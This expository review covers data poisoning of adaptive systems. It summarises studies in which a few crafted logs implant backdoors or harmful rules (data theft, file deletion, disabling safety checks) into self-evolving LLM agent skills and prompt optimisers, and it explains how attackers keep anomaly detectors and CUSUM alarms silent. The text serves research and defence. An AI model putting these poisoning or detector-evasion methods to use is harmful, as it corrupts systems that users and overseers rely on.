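A controller that recomputes itself from its own measurements learns from numbers. Software agents built on language models, the programs behind chatbots, can also learn from written records of their work. These agents carry out tasks in steps, for example by running code to edit a spreadsheet.

### Learning without retraining

Retraining a language model is expensive, so many agents change the text the model reads instead of its weights. The agent records each attempt in a log called a trajectory. A second model reads a batch of these logs and looks for what led to success or failure. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this second model the evolver. The evolver writes the lessons into a skill, a file of instructions that the agent can load for later tasks.

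| Part of the adaptive loop | Evolving Khepera | Skill-learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| What can change (θ) | Network weights | Skill files |
| Sensor data | Infrared readings | Logs of attempts |
| Fitness | Score for speed and distance from walls | Judgement of whether an attempt succeeded |
| Variation | Random changes to weights | Edits based on the logs |
| Selection | The better controller becomes the incumbent | An edit becomes part of the stored skill |

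SkillOpt closely resembles the (1+1) algorithm. It marks a batch of tasks against reference answers, edits its skill file, and tests the edited version on separate validation tasks. It keeps the edit only if the new version scores higher than the current version. Other systems rely more on the evolver's judgement. SkillClaw pools logs from many users, and its evolver decides whether to refine a skill, create one or do nothing. Every user then receives the result. Trace2Skill analyses successes and failures separately and merges the lessons in stages.

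A false sensor reading on the Khepera can affect which challenger wins but not how the algorithm mutates the incumbent, because random mutation does not use the sensor data. In a skill-learning agent, a false log can also determine which changes the evolver proposes.

### Three logs out of thirty

*When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether an ordinary user could exploit this. The attacker can read the installed skill and contribute logs, but cannot see other users' logs, edit the skill or change the evolver.

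In each SkillClaw trial, the evolver received 30 logs of spreadsheet work, three of them from the attacker. The attacker wanted the skill to include one of four behaviours: sending out confidential data, deleting source files, installing software from the attacker's source, or switching off safety checks. The researchers used harmless stand-ins for all four. They ran 25 trials of each behaviour with each of six models as the evolver, and the behaviour entered the skill in 546 of the 600 trials.

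The total ranged from 70 out of 100 for GPT-5.4 to 100 out of 100 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Much of GPT-5.4's shortfall came from the false software source, which it wrote into the skill in only 7 of 25 trials. It wrote the other three behaviours into the skill in 63 of 75 trials.

The attack succeeded more often when more logs repeated the behaviour. In a smaller set of tests with 30 logs, one attacker log succeeded in 5 of 25 trials, two in 21 and three in all 25. Three attacker logs among 100 still succeeded in 22 of 25. An evolver is supposed to ignore accidents and keep recurring patterns, so a few matching logs can look like a useful lesson. The attack also relied on the logs presenting the behaviour as a reason for the task's outcome. When Chen and colleagues just inserted the behaviour at one point, it entered the skill in 8 of 25 trials.

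Trace2Skill was less vulnerable, and attacks on it succeeded in 369 of 600 trials. Attacks meant to make the agent switch off safety checks had worked most often in SkillClaw, but they succeeded in only 28 of 150 trials in Trace2Skill. The attacker's logs in that test were records of failed tasks, and removing a safety check did not look like a plausible repair.

The SkillClaw tests ran with two optional quality checks switched off, so they may overstate the risk to a system that uses those checks. The attack's results also depend on the set-up. In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tried the attack nine times on Trace2Skill and nine times on another system, and never got the complete behaviour into a skill. But in their larger tests, the same attack did change how agents performed.

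### From a written rule to an action

Chen and colleagues examined only the text of the skills and did not run them. A rule in a skill file has no effect until an agent loads the skill and follows the rule.

Lin and colleagues therefore divide an attack into four stages: the evolver writes the rule, the agent loads it, the agent follows it, and the intended effect occurs. In one of their cases, the evolver wrote the rule but the agent loaded no skill. In another, the agent loaded the skill but left out the required step. Improving an attack at one stage can also make it fail at the next. One change raised the rate at which the evolver wrote the rule from 40 to 80 per cent, but the agent then never loaded the rule.

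In *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, Luo, Wang and Shu (2026) measured how agents behaved after learning from poisoned logs. Their attacker can only submit tasks, and tries to implant a backdoor triggered by a particular word or worksheet name. The agent learned from 40 logs, half of them from tasks that carried the attack, and then worked on new tasks. The implanted actions were harmless, such as adding a line to an answer.

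An attack counted as successful only if the agent performed the action exactly and completed the original task. The success rate on triggered tasks, averaged over three task types, ranged from 45.6 to 70.6 per cent, depending on the model and learning system. In a test on SkillOpt, the rate was still 39.4 per cent when only 5 of the 40 logs were attack logs. Five further rounds of learning from clean tasks did not steadily weaken the backdoor.

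Lin and colleagues reported higher success rates for an attacker who practises on a copy of the learning system and then adds 20 tasks to the 40 or 50 that the agent learns from. Across twelve combinations of learning system and task type, agents performed the implanted action in an average of 79.6 per cent of triggered tasks. Their accuracy on ordinary tasks was only 1.1 percentage points lower than after clean learning, so a routine performance test would probably not have revealed the attack.

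### False reference answers

An attacker can also falsify the reference answers a system uses to mark its attempts. Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this to SkillOpt in *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*. They added a trigger to 30 per cent of 400 training questions and replaced the reference answers to those questions. In all three runs, the agent later gave the attacker's answer to all 200 new questions with the trigger and to none of 200 without it.

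The same approach failed on spreadsheet tasks, with no successes in 120 attempts. The model that proposed edits reworded the attacker's exact rule as general advice. When the researchers told the model to preserve exact wording, a limit on the number of edits still removed the rule in two of three runs. The rewording and the edit limit, which are meant to keep skills general and short, protected the agent by accident.

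In a smaller experiment, Koh and colleagues tested how a rule gets written separately from how it gets selected. They falsified 10 of 100 training answers and left the validation answers alone. SkillOpt repeatedly produced candidates with the attacker's rule, but none beat the current skill. In three more runs, they also falsified 5, 10 or 20 of the 100 validation answers, and each time SkillOpt selected a candidate with the rule.

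In the run with 10 false validation answers, the winning candidate scored 77 and the incumbent scored 70. The candidate matched all 10 false answers and 67 of the 90 genuine ones. A skill without the rule would probably match none of the false answers. If the incumbent matched none, it matched 70 genuine ones, three more than the candidate, and SkillOpt replaced a better skill with a worse one.

With 400 training questions, the attack worked even though the validation answers were accurate. None of the validation questions contained the trigger, so the rule could not change a candidate's score. It could enter the skill alongside a useful edit that raised the score, which Koh and colleagues call a carrier effect.

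### False scores and user ratings

A prompt optimiser repeatedly rewrites a language model's standing instructions to improve a score. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 both to answer requests and to rewrite its own instructions over 50 rounds. All the requests were harmful, and the optimiser's stated goal was helpfulness.

At first, the model gave harmful answers to 7 per cent of a separate set of test requests. With genuine helpfulness scores, this rate stayed at or below 5 per cent during optimisation. The researchers then secretly replaced the scores with ratings of how harmful the answers were, and the rate peaked at 54 per cent. The optimiser followed these ratings even though they contradicted its stated goal.

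Even without an attacker, changing the score can lead to harmful answers. When the researchers replaced the helpfulness score with a genuine correctness score, harmful answers peaked at 27 per cent. This is closer to reward hacking than to poisoning, because the score was accurate.

User ratings can change the model's weights as well as its instructions. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who could only write prompts and rate the answers. The attacker prompted the model so that it sometimes produced a false statement, and rated those answers positively. The researchers retrained a small open model on 2,000 rated answers, 10 per cent of them from the attacker.

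When asked to choose between two statements about an invented animal, the retrained model picked the false one 51 or 65 per cent of the time, depending on the attacker's prompts, up from 5 per cent before the attack. The false claim rarely appeared in answers to open questions, even with much more poisoned data. But a similar attack led the model to use an insecure setting in 60 per cent of open-ended programming answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to teach it a new fact.

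Genuine ratings did little to dilute the false ones. In a test with fake financial news, adding 100 poisoned examples to 10,000 ordinary ones made the model choose the false version 73 per cent of the time, up from 34 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the poisoned examples all pushing the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and do not counteract them. A second training method was much less affected by the attack on the invented animal. The study did not test commercial services.

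### Records that contain instructions and arguments

Logs and user requests can contain instructions that the model learning from them may follow, because it reads them as text, just as it reads its own instructions. A false infrared reading can only distort a measurement, for example by making a wall seem further away.

Zhao and colleagues showed this with an attacker who had no access to the real scores. The attacker wrote fake scores into the requests, giving high scores to those likely to produce harmful answers. Harmful answers peaked at 30 per cent, even though the optimiser also received the real helpfulness scores. When only a tenth of the requests came from the harmful set, the peak was 18 per cent.

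A bad explanation of accurate data can also mislead a model that judges which lessons to keep. In the main attack by Zhang and colleagues, every log records a real success with a correct result. The attacker selects tasks in which a habit happened to help and adds notes attributing the success to it. The evolver then recommends the habit for tasks where it does not work.

Accurate logs combined with the notes lowered an agent's accuracy from 94 to 24 per cent on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Without the notes, accuracy was 96 per cent, so the logs alone did no harm. The drop required both the notes and logs chosen from varied types of task. On a programming test, however, removing the notes made little difference.

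In reward-poisoning theory, this attack would cost nothing, because every score is genuine.

### Defences and their failures

Scanning only the finished skills for malicious content may miss attacks that were detectable in the logs. In *SkillJack* (2026), Ying, Wu and colleagues used a language model to look for malicious content in poisoned logs and in the skills that a system called SkillX made from them. The model flagged 98.5 per cent of the logs but only 11.4 per cent of the skills. In a second system, the figures were 100 and 44.4 per cent. Scanning the logs would have caught nearly all of these attacks, but the accurate logs used by Zhang and colleagues contain no openly malicious text.

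Deleting poisoned logs does not remove the skills that an evolver has already made from them. In a test by Ying and colleagues, 80 per cent of the skill-based attacks survived the deletion. They counted an attack as surviving if the agent still selected a skill that their detectors classed as harmful. They did not check whether the agent would carry out the harmful action.

Deleting the rule itself worked in the one run where Koh and colleagues tried it, but someone has to find the rule first. SkillOpt's routine edits may not remove it by chance, because in two of the three successful question-answering runs, the rule was in a section of the skill that those edits are not allowed to change.

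Luo and colleagues compared two models with versions that had built-in safeguards and found inconsistent protection. With safeguards, the attack's success rate fell from 53.9 to 43.3 per cent for the smaller model but rose from 47.8 to 51.7 per cent for the larger one.

In the test of imitation scores by Zhao and colleagues, marking where each user's request begins and ends lowered the peak rate of harmful answers from 30 to 15 per cent, still about twice the starting rate. The markers would not help if the attacker controlled the real scores.

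Chen and colleagues tested a filter that checks where a lesson comes from. It requires support from at least three users and three separate groups of logs, rejects lessons that one source dominates, and penalises logs with very similar wording. It blocked all 25 poisoned lessons that came from a single group and accepted the one genuine lesson they tested. One genuine lesson is too few to estimate how often the filter would reject useful ones, and an attacker with several accounts could imitate independent users.

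A defence that learns from experience can also be poisoned. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack on a system that writes new security rules after it detects harmful behaviour. The attacker supplies a real attack, which the system correctly identifies, but the system then learns a rule so broad that it blocks legitimate actions as well as that attack.

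## Detecting manipulation and telling it from ordinary change

Sensor readings are in one respect easier to check than the text in an agent's logs, because a model of the plant can predict them. The residual, r, is the difference between a measurement and its prediction. A large residual suggests that something is wrong with the sensor, the plant or the model.

### Residuals and CUSUM

The simplest test raises an alarm whenever |r| exceeds a threshold. Engineers have to set the threshold high enough that ordinary noise rarely crosses it, so the test misses small errors however long they last. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, catches small persistent errors by adding up the residuals. After each reading, a running total S becomes

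max(0, S + |r| − ν),

and the alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance ν (nu) lets the total shrink while residuals are small.

Suppose ν is 0.2 and h is 1. A fault that raises |r| to 0.3 would never cross a simple threshold of 0.5, but it adds 0.1 to the total at each reading, so the alarm goes off at the eleventh.

An attack is stealthy if it keeps a stated detection statistic below its alarm threshold. Such an attack is always possible against CUSUM. If S is zero and the attacker keeps every |r| at or below ν, then S + |r| − ν is never above zero, so S stays at zero and the alarm is never raised. The attacker can also start with one residual of ν + h (1.2 here), which brings S exactly to its limit, h, and then hold it there with residuals of ν.

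The false ripple that moved the extremum-seeking pump from its best speed, 5, to a speed of 6 had an amplitude of 0.2. Even with a perfect model of the pump's efficiency at every speed, the residual would never exceed 0.2, so this CUSUM would stay at zero.

Lowering ν makes smaller manipulations detectable but can cause false alarms. If ordinary residuals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, |r| averages 0.08, and S climbs without any attack when ν is below that. Using signed residuals, with separate totals for the positive and negative directions, allows a lower ν because ordinary residuals cancel out over time. This would expose a smaller constant bias, but a fast ripple like the pump's would still largely cancel out.

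### Detectors that relearn what is normal

An attacker can push readings further without setting off an alarm if the detector keeps updating its baseline for normal operation. Suppose the baseline moves 1 per cent of the way towards each reading, and the alarm goes off if a reading is more than 1.0 from the baseline. If an attacker keeps every reading 0.9 above the current baseline, each reading raises the baseline by 0.009. After 1,000 readings, the baseline has risen by 9 units without an alarm. With a fixed baseline, any reading more than 1.0 above it would have set off the alarm.

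Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far this strategy can shift a detector's centre. Their detector calculates the centre of past data and rejects any point farther from it than a set radius. The attacker does best to place each point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the intended attack. If each new point has a fixed weight of 1/n, i such points shift the centre by i/n radii. The 1 per cent baseline corresponds to n = 100, so 1,000 points at the edge would shift it by 10 radii.

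A detector that remembers everything is much harder to shift, because each new point counts for less than the one before. If it starts with n points, the shift is at most

ln(1 + i/n)

radii. Moving the centre by 9 radii then takes at least 810,000 points instead of 900. But such a detector also becomes very slow to follow real change. Kloft and Laskov tried a compromise that discards the stored point most similar to the new one, which keeps the remaining data varied. In simulations, the shift still grew in proportion to the number of attack points.

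These results assume that the attacker supplies every point. If the attacker supplies only a share p, the genuine points pull the centre back. An attack point moves the centre forward by 1/n of a radius, while a genuine point moves it back, on average, by 1/n of the current shift D. The two effects balance when p = (1 − p)D, so the expected shift never exceeds

D = p/(1 − p)

radii. An attacker with 5 per cent of the points can expect to shift the centre by no more than 0.053 radii, even with unlimited time. A shift of 9 radii would take 90 per cent of the points.

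This calculation assumes that the detector accepts every genuine point, but a shifted detector will start to reject some. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a rule that restores a safe earlier state and pauses learning if false alarms become too frequent. With a limit of 0.5 per cent false alarms, the bound for the same attacker rises only to 0.058.

They tested the theory on recorded web requests and 20 kinds of attack on web servers. An attacker would have to supply between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic, depending on the kind of attack, before the detector accepted the attack. In a simulation of one attack with a predicted minimum of 15.2 per cent, the attack failed at 14 per cent and succeeded at 16.

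The bound is useful for a busy website or a swarm that pools reports from many robots. It doesn't protect a controller that relies on one compromised sensor, because the attacker supplies all the readings.

### Gradual poisoning of a water-plant detector

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) tests the gradual strategy on data from SWaT, a scaled-down water-treatment plant in Singapore used for research. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a stretch of sensor data and tries to reconstruct it. It raises an alarm if the reconstruction error stays above a threshold, and it retrains periodically on new data that caused no alarm.

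The attacker controls one water-level sensor and wants, for example, to report a low level when the tank is full, so that it overflows. The controller and the detector both receive the false reading. The simpler of the two attack methods works as follows:

1. The attacker creates a signal halfway between the normal one and the planned false one.
2. If this signal would raise an alarm, the attacker tries a smaller step.
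3. Otherwise the attacker sends it, the detector retrains on it, and the next step starts from there.
4. The attacker stops when the planned signal no longer raises an alarm.

Kravchik and colleagues simulated seven attacks from the SWaT dataset. When the detector examined two time steps at once, the simpler of two methods succeeded in all seven cases, using between 1 and 11 falsified stretches of signal. With 30 time steps, it succeeded in six cases and needed between 5 and 39 stretches. The other method, which calculates how each change to the signal would affect the trained network, succeeded in six cases with two time steps and in four with 30.

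Examining longer stretches made poisoning harder and reduced the detector's score on ordinary attacks by only about 2 per cent. Lowering the alarm threshold also helped. On artificial signals, the researchers combined a detector that examined 2 time steps with one that examined 22. The largest attack they tried needed 8 falsified stretches against the first detector, 5 against the second and 62 against both together.

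The attacker in these tests knew the detector's internal parameters and retraining schedule. The calculations were too slow for a real-time attack, and the researchers used recordings rather than a running plant.

An earlier study, *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), also tested an autoencoder that retrained on SWaT data, but found it resilient against all ten relevant attacks in the dataset. The number of time steps and the alarm threshold made a large difference in the later tests, so settings like these may explain the disagreement.

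Good performance on clean data is weak evidence of how well a detector withstands poisoning. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained eleven detectors on SWaT data after adding attack records to the supposedly normal examples. They trained each detector only once, so they didn't test gradual poisoning. They measured the F1 score, which is 1 for a detector that finds every attack without false alarms.

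One of the best detectors on clean data compares each reading with its nearest neighbours. Its score fell from 0.88 to 0.40 when the researchers added attack records equal to 1 per cent of the normal data. An isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits separate a reading from the rest, scored 0.73 on clean data, and its score did not measurably fall even when the attack records equalled 10 per cent of the normal data.

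### Concept drift

Concept drift is a change over time in the distribution of data or in the relationship a model has learned from that data. It can be sudden, as when a sensor breaks, or gradual, as when wear slowly changes a pump's best speed.

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes how software detects drift, or change in the data over time. Most drift detectors track a model's errors or compare recent data with older data. A common one, ADWIN, keeps a window of each and signals drift when their averages differ by more than a threshold. Detectors typically give a warning first, after which the system collects recent data and trains a replacement model in the background. A second signal, the drift alarm, puts the replacement into use. An attacker who triggers both signals with false data therefore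 also supplies the data that train the replacement.

After the alarm, the operator must choose a speed without knowing whether the pump has really changed. Suppose the readings now indicate a best speed of 7 instead of 5. If wear caused the change, staying at 5 loses 4 units of efficiency. If an attacker faked it, moving to 7 also loses 4. A compromise speed of 6 loses only 1 in either case, but the attacker could then fake another change. Never adapting would defeat the attacker, but the controller's settings would become outdated as the pump wore.

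Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) show in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that commonly used detection methods miss drift that follows certain patterns. For example, a detector that compares only averages would not react if a sensor that used to read 5 began to alternate between 4 and 6.

An attack can affect a drift detector differently from the model the detector protects. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, found that attacks designed for software that recognises malicious programs worked differently against the accompanying drift detectors. Testing the detector and the model separately could therefore give a misleading picture of the whole system.

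### Separating adversarial drift from natural drift

Korycki and Krawczyk tried to build a drift detector that responds to real change but not to poisoning. They distinguish two kinds of attack. In the first, an attacker inserts isolated false records, which slow or distort adaptation to real drift. In the second, the attacker inserts a coherent group of false records that looks like a new pattern and can trigger a drift alarm by itself.

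Their detector is a small neural network that learns to reproduce recent data. It signals drift when the earlier trend in its reconstruction error no longer helps forecast the later one. Two additions are meant to protect it from poisoning. One limits the influence of extreme examples on its training, and the other switches off inputs that appear corrupted.

Korycki and Krawczyk compared their drift detector with five standard ones on twelve data streams of 1 million to 9.6 million records each. Six streams were artificial, and six came from real sources such as laboratory sensors and network traffic. Each detector controlled when the same kind of classifier retrained. In one experiment, the researchers mislabelled 5 to 25 per cent of the records. In the other, they inserted 10 to 100 groups of 250 artificial records.

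The new detector ranked first for robustness on all twelve streams in both experiments. Even with 25 per cent false labels, its classifier's accuracy did not drop sharply on any stream. With the standard detectors, accuracy often approached random guessing as the share of false labels grew.

The attacks were fairly crude, however, because the false labels were random and nobody adapted the attack to the new detector. Korycki and Krawczyk also assume that poisoned records will usually be a small minority and may come in bursts, while real drift becomes more and more established. An attacker with lasting control of a sensor could keep up a false change as long as a real one would last. Comparing against a model trained on trusted data, as Asadi and colleagues did for drone swarms, doesn't need this assumption, but real drift makes that data out of date.

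### Testing a batch of records

An engineer who computes a controller from stored records can test the whole batch first. Russo (2022), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, examined which tests would reveal poisoning. For a single state variable, the plant follows

x⁺ = ax + bu + w,

where w is random noise. The engineer estimates a and b by least squares, which means choosing the values that minimise the sum of the squared residuals.

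If an attacker replaced the recorded commands with fresh random numbers from the same distribution, tests on the commands alone would find nothing wrong. But the false commands are unrelated to the recorded states, so the estimate of b tends to zero as the number of records grows.

An F-test can reveal poisoned data by comparing how well a model fits the data with and without the commands. In an example with a = 0.7, b = 0.5 and 100 records, the F statistic was about 29 for genuine data and 0.6 for poisoned data. The low value means the commands seem to have no effect on the plant. That should make an engineer suspicious, although a disconnected actuator would produce the same result.

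A second test measures the variance of the residuals. In the same example, the noise and the commands each have a variance of 1. Replacing the commands leaves their real effect, 0.5u, unexplained, so the residual variance rises from 1 to about 1.25. Russo proved that an attack chosen independently of the noise can never lower the expected sum of squared residuals. The test requires the engineer to know how large the noise normally is.

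The third test checks whether successive residuals are correlated. A false state reading affects two of them, first as the result of one step and then as the starting point of the next. If one reading is 1 too high and a is 0.7, the first residual rises by 1 and the second falls by 0.7, a pattern that independent noise would not keep producing.

An attacker who knows the tests can design an attack to evade them. Russo's stealthy attack searches for the data changes that distort the estimates most, while limiting their size and keeping the residuals, their correlations and the F statistic close to their original values.

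He tried it on a simulated plant with four state variables and 500 time steps. With a limit of 5 per cent on each quantity, the estimated dynamics were so wrong that the predicted next state could be off by about twice the size of the current state. The test statistics showed no anomaly. However, the attacker needs the complete dataset because the method adjusts 2,504 numbers together.

### An attack that leaves the anomaly score unchanged

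An attacker may not need the complete dataset. In *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (October 2026), the attacker alters each state reading as it arrives, using a rule prepared beforehand.

The engineer in this study starts with a set of models consistent with what is known about the plant. For each model, they calculate the residual at every step, square it, divide it by the variance of the noise, and add up the results. The lowest total across the models is the anomaly score, and the engineer rejects the data if the score exceeds a threshold. With several state variables, the calculation also accounts for correlations in the noise.

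The simplest attack reverses the sign of every state reading. Take the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u. The record (x = 1, u = 1, x⁺ = 2.2) becomes (−1, 1, −2.2), which fits

x⁺ = 1.2x − u

perfectly. If the plant is noisy, each residual changes sign but its square stays the same, so the score does not change either. An engineer who wants to bring x to zero in one step now chooses u = 1.2x. On the true plant this gives x⁺ = 2.4x, so any deviation more than doubles at every step.

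With several state variables, the attacker multiplies the state by a matrix. The paper considers all rules that multiply the state and add an offset, and proves which of them preserve the score for every possible dataset. The matrix must be the same at every step, the offset must be zero, and the matrix must rotate or reflect the state once the variables are scaled by their noise. It must also turn every model that the engineer considers possible into another such model.

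The attacker must know the true plant, the noise, the anomaly score and the engineer's design method, and be able to alter every state variable. The theorem also assumes that the engineer knows nothing about how the commands affect the plant. An engineer who knew only that a positive command raises x would reject the records with reversed signs.

The researchers simulated a suspension system with four state variables, two commands and 15 time steps. The table shows the largest eigenvalue magnitude of the true plant under the resulting controller. This was 0.92 with clean data, and the system is unstable if it exceeds 1.

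| Attack | Total size of changes | Largest eigenvalue magnitude | Anomaly score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Score-preserving | 23.2 | 2.67 | Practically 0 |
| Earlier optimised attack | 21.4 | 1.23 | 22,100 |
| Random noise | 16.4 | 0.95 | 60,200 |

The data contained no noise, which exaggerates the contrast, because any alteration that does not fit a linear model stands out in noise-free records. The attack also depended on large changes. When the researchers adjusted it to make smaller changes, the largest eigenvalue magnitude was still 1.66 with changes of 15.6, but with changes of 9.0 it fell to 0.99 and the system remained stable. Another check, such as comparing the data with the suspension's normal range of movement, might therefore catch the attack. The rule preserves the score on data the attacker has never seen, but it may do less damage there because the attacker optimised it on one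 recording.

### Secret test signals

These tests all examine only the data they receive. Watermarking is an active test that adds a small, secret random signal to the commands and looks for its effect in the readings. Russo names it as a possible defence.

Suppose the plant follows x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, and the controller commands u = −0.7x + e, where e is the secret signal. If the readings are genuine, then

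x⁺ − 0.5x = e + w.

The detector calculates the left-hand side from the readings, multiplies it by e, and averages the product over many steps. With standard deviations of 0.1 for the noise and 0.05 for the signal, the average for genuine readings tends towards 0.05², or 0.0025. If an attacker replays an old recording, the readings are unrelated to the current signal, and the average tends towards zero. After 100 steps, chance variation in the average is only about 0.0006, so the two cases are usually easy to tell apart.

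The signal disturbs the plant as extra noise would, and in this example it raises the mean squared deviation from the target by 25 per cent. Halving the signal would reduce the increase to about 6 per cent, but the test would need more than three times as many steps to be as reliable. The disturbance is of some use to a controller that repeatedly recomputes itself, because such a controller needs varied commands anyway.

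A watermark exposes readings that no longer respond to the commands, but it doesn't expose every false reading. If an attacker adds a constant bias to genuine readings, they still contain the effect of the secret signal, and the average stays at 0.0025. Reversing the sign of every reading would change the average to −0.0025, but an engineer could tell this was wrong only if they knew which way the commands push the plant.

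The signal also has to stay secret, because an attacker who can measure the actuator's movements quickly enough could add the expected response to a false reading. The regular oscillation in extremum seeking would therefore be a poor watermark.

If ordinary wear halves the actuator's strength, the average falls to 0.00125, just as it would if an attacker replaced genuine readings with old ones half the time.

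## Checking results before they influence selection

If a test of incoming data doesn't settle whether a result is false, an engineer can obtain the result again, preferably from a different source. Doing this for every result at least doubles the number of results the system must obtain, so most systems check only some. Their designers also have to decide whether the learner may use a result while its check is pending.

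### Evolution on volunteers' computers

MilkyWay@Home uses volunteers' computers, called hosts, to fit models of our galaxy to telescope data. *Validating Evolutionary Algorithms on Volunteer Computing Grids* (Desell, Magdon-Ismail and colleagues, 2010) describes how the project validates the hosts' results. It had more than 27,000 hosts at the time. Some hosts are faulty, and some volunteers may invent scores to earn credit.

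One group of searches concerns a dwarf galaxy that the Milky Way has pulled apart. An evolutionary algorithm proposes values such as the dwarf's original mass, a host simulates what would have happened to it, and the fitness measures how well the simulated stars match the observed ones. Desell, Magdon-Ismail and colleagues report in *Evolving N-Body Simulations to Determine the Origin and Structure* that a simulation takes 15 hours on average and a search needs at least 30,000 of them. One computer would need about 51 years to run them all once and 103 years to run them all twice.

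*An Analysis of Massively Distributed Evolutionary Algorithms* (Desell, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) used simulations to test an asynchronous method in which the server does not wait for any particular host. The server creates a new candidate whenever a host requests work and records the score if one comes back. Checks can therefore run in the background while the search continues.

The project used two validation strategies, which differ in when a promising candidate may become a parent:

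- Pessimistic validation breeds only from confirmed candidates. The server sends copies of the task to other hosts and waits until enough results match, which can easily take a day with 15-hour simulations.
- Optimistic validation breeds from the candidate at once and removes it later if the copies disagree.

Optimistic validation is faster when nearly all reports are honest, but its risk depends on how the algorithm picks parents. The searches for the dwarf galaxy built new candidates around the best one in the population, so a single false top score could affect every candidate the server created until that score failed its check. If the algorithm picked parents at random from a population of 300, the false candidate would be the main parent of only about one in 300 new candidates.

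Desell and colleagues report that their validation strategies significantly reduced the time needed to get good fits. Much of the reduction probably came from not checking poor results, which would not have entered the population anyway. If one result in fifty is good enough to enter, confirming only those results with one extra simulation each adds 2 per cent to the work, instead of the 100 per cent added by checking every result.

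### Good candidates reported as poor

If the server checks only apparent improvements, it catches inflated scores but discards good candidates that hosts report as poor. Cheats can also earn credit by inventing bad scores. The MilkyWay@home forum post *DAIS 2010 paper* explains that the project added checks of randomly selected results for that reason.

Desell and colleagues later replaced the fixed checking rate with a separate rate for each host. The server initially checks 10 per cent of a host's poor results. The rate rises by 10 percentage points, up to 100 per cent, each time other hosts agree on a result that contradicts the host's. It falls by a twentieth of its current value, but never below 10 per cent, each time a check confirms the host's result.

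A host that falsifies every score is soon caught. If all its results look poor, the rate at which they are checked reaches 100 per cent after nine failed checks. This takes about 28 results on average, of which 19 go unchecked. But a host that rarely falsifies scores can keep its checking rate low, because one failed check doubles the rate from 10 to 20 per cent and 14 successful checks bring it back to 10. Such a host could report poor candidates accurately and understate only the good ones, and nearly nine in ten of its false scores would go unchecked.

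The damage is modest when the attacker controls only some of the hosts. If a fifth of the hosts hid every good candidate and the server caught one in ten of these false reports, the search would lose 18 per cent of its improvements and take about 22 per cent longer.

The gap is more dangerous for a robot that re-evaluates its incumbent controller, because one falsely low score can make the robot discard a good controller. The program would therefore also have to confirm any large drop in the incumbent's score before replacing the stored value.

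### When an accepted result fails its check

MilkyWay@Home removes a result from the population if it does not match the confirmed one. The removed candidate's offspring can stay because hosts score them separately, so the parent's false score does not make theirs false. Evaluating them may still waste computing time.

A (1+1) algorithm has more to undo. In the earlier example, a false score of 0.65 let a poor challenger replace an incumbent worth 0.60. If that score fails its check ten trials later, the program has to restore the old incumbent and the mutation size σ, which dropped to its minimum when the challenger won. It should then review the ten trials, because the controller worth 0.62 that lost to the false score would have beaten the old incumbent. The program can recover that controller only if it kept the weights and scores of rejected candidates.

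Particle swarm optimisation, which MilkyWay@Home also used, can retain the effect of a false score in a different way. Each candidate has a velocity that carries it through the range of possible settings, and the best position found so far pulls all candidates towards it. Removing a false best position stops its pull but does not reset the velocities. In the simulations by Desell and colleagues, half of each velocity carried over to the next step. A candidate moving 10 units per step towards a false best position would therefore drift up to another 10 units after the correction (5, then 2.5, and so on) if nothing else pulled on it. Travis (2010), in *new searches testing different validation types*, announced that MilkyWay@Home had begun trying optimistic and pessimistic validation on particle swarm searches too.

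Some effects of trying an unconfirmed controller cannot be reversed. If the robot hits a wall, restoring the old weights will not repair the robot. Pessimistic validation does not prevent such damage if the check consists of driving the robot with the new controller.

### How many repetitions are enough

Suppose each evaluation is false with probability 0.2, and all false reports about a candidate agree with one another. If the program evaluates the candidate three times and takes the majority result, the verdict is wrong when two or three reports are false:

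3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

A majority vote of five evaluations has a 5.8 per cent chance of being wrong. That may be acceptable for one candidate, but an evolutionary algorithm compares many. With 100 candidates, the chance that all 100 votes are right is 0.942¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3 per cent.

| Evaluations per candidate | Wrong verdict on one candidate | At least one wrong verdict in 100 | Time for 100 candidates at 14 seconds per trial |
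|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20% | Almost 100% | 23 minutes |
| 3 | 10.4% | Almost 100% | 70 minutes |
| 5 | 5.8% | 99.7% | 1 hour 57 minutes |
| 25 | 0.04% | 3.6% | 9 hours 43 minutes |

If each of the 100 candidates is evaluated five times, about six of the verdicts will be wrong. Selection favours highly rated candidates, so the winner's chance of having a wrong verdict is much higher than 6 per cent. If only half of the wrong verdicts are too favourable, and candidates with those verdicts always beat accurately rated ones, the winner will have a wrong verdict 95 per cent of the time.

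Repeating evaluations only for candidates that are about to be selected is more efficient. Suppose every false report gives a top score. The program evaluates each of the 100 candidates once, re-evaluates the highest scorer 15 times, and accepts the majority result of those 15. If the candidate fails, the program moves on to the next highest. It usually has to reject about 20 false leaders before it reaches a genuine one. This takes about 415 evaluations, compared with 500 for taking a majority of five for every candidate, and lowers the chance of accepting a false leader from 99.7 to about 8 per cent. However, this procedure would not recover a good candidate whose first score was falsely low.

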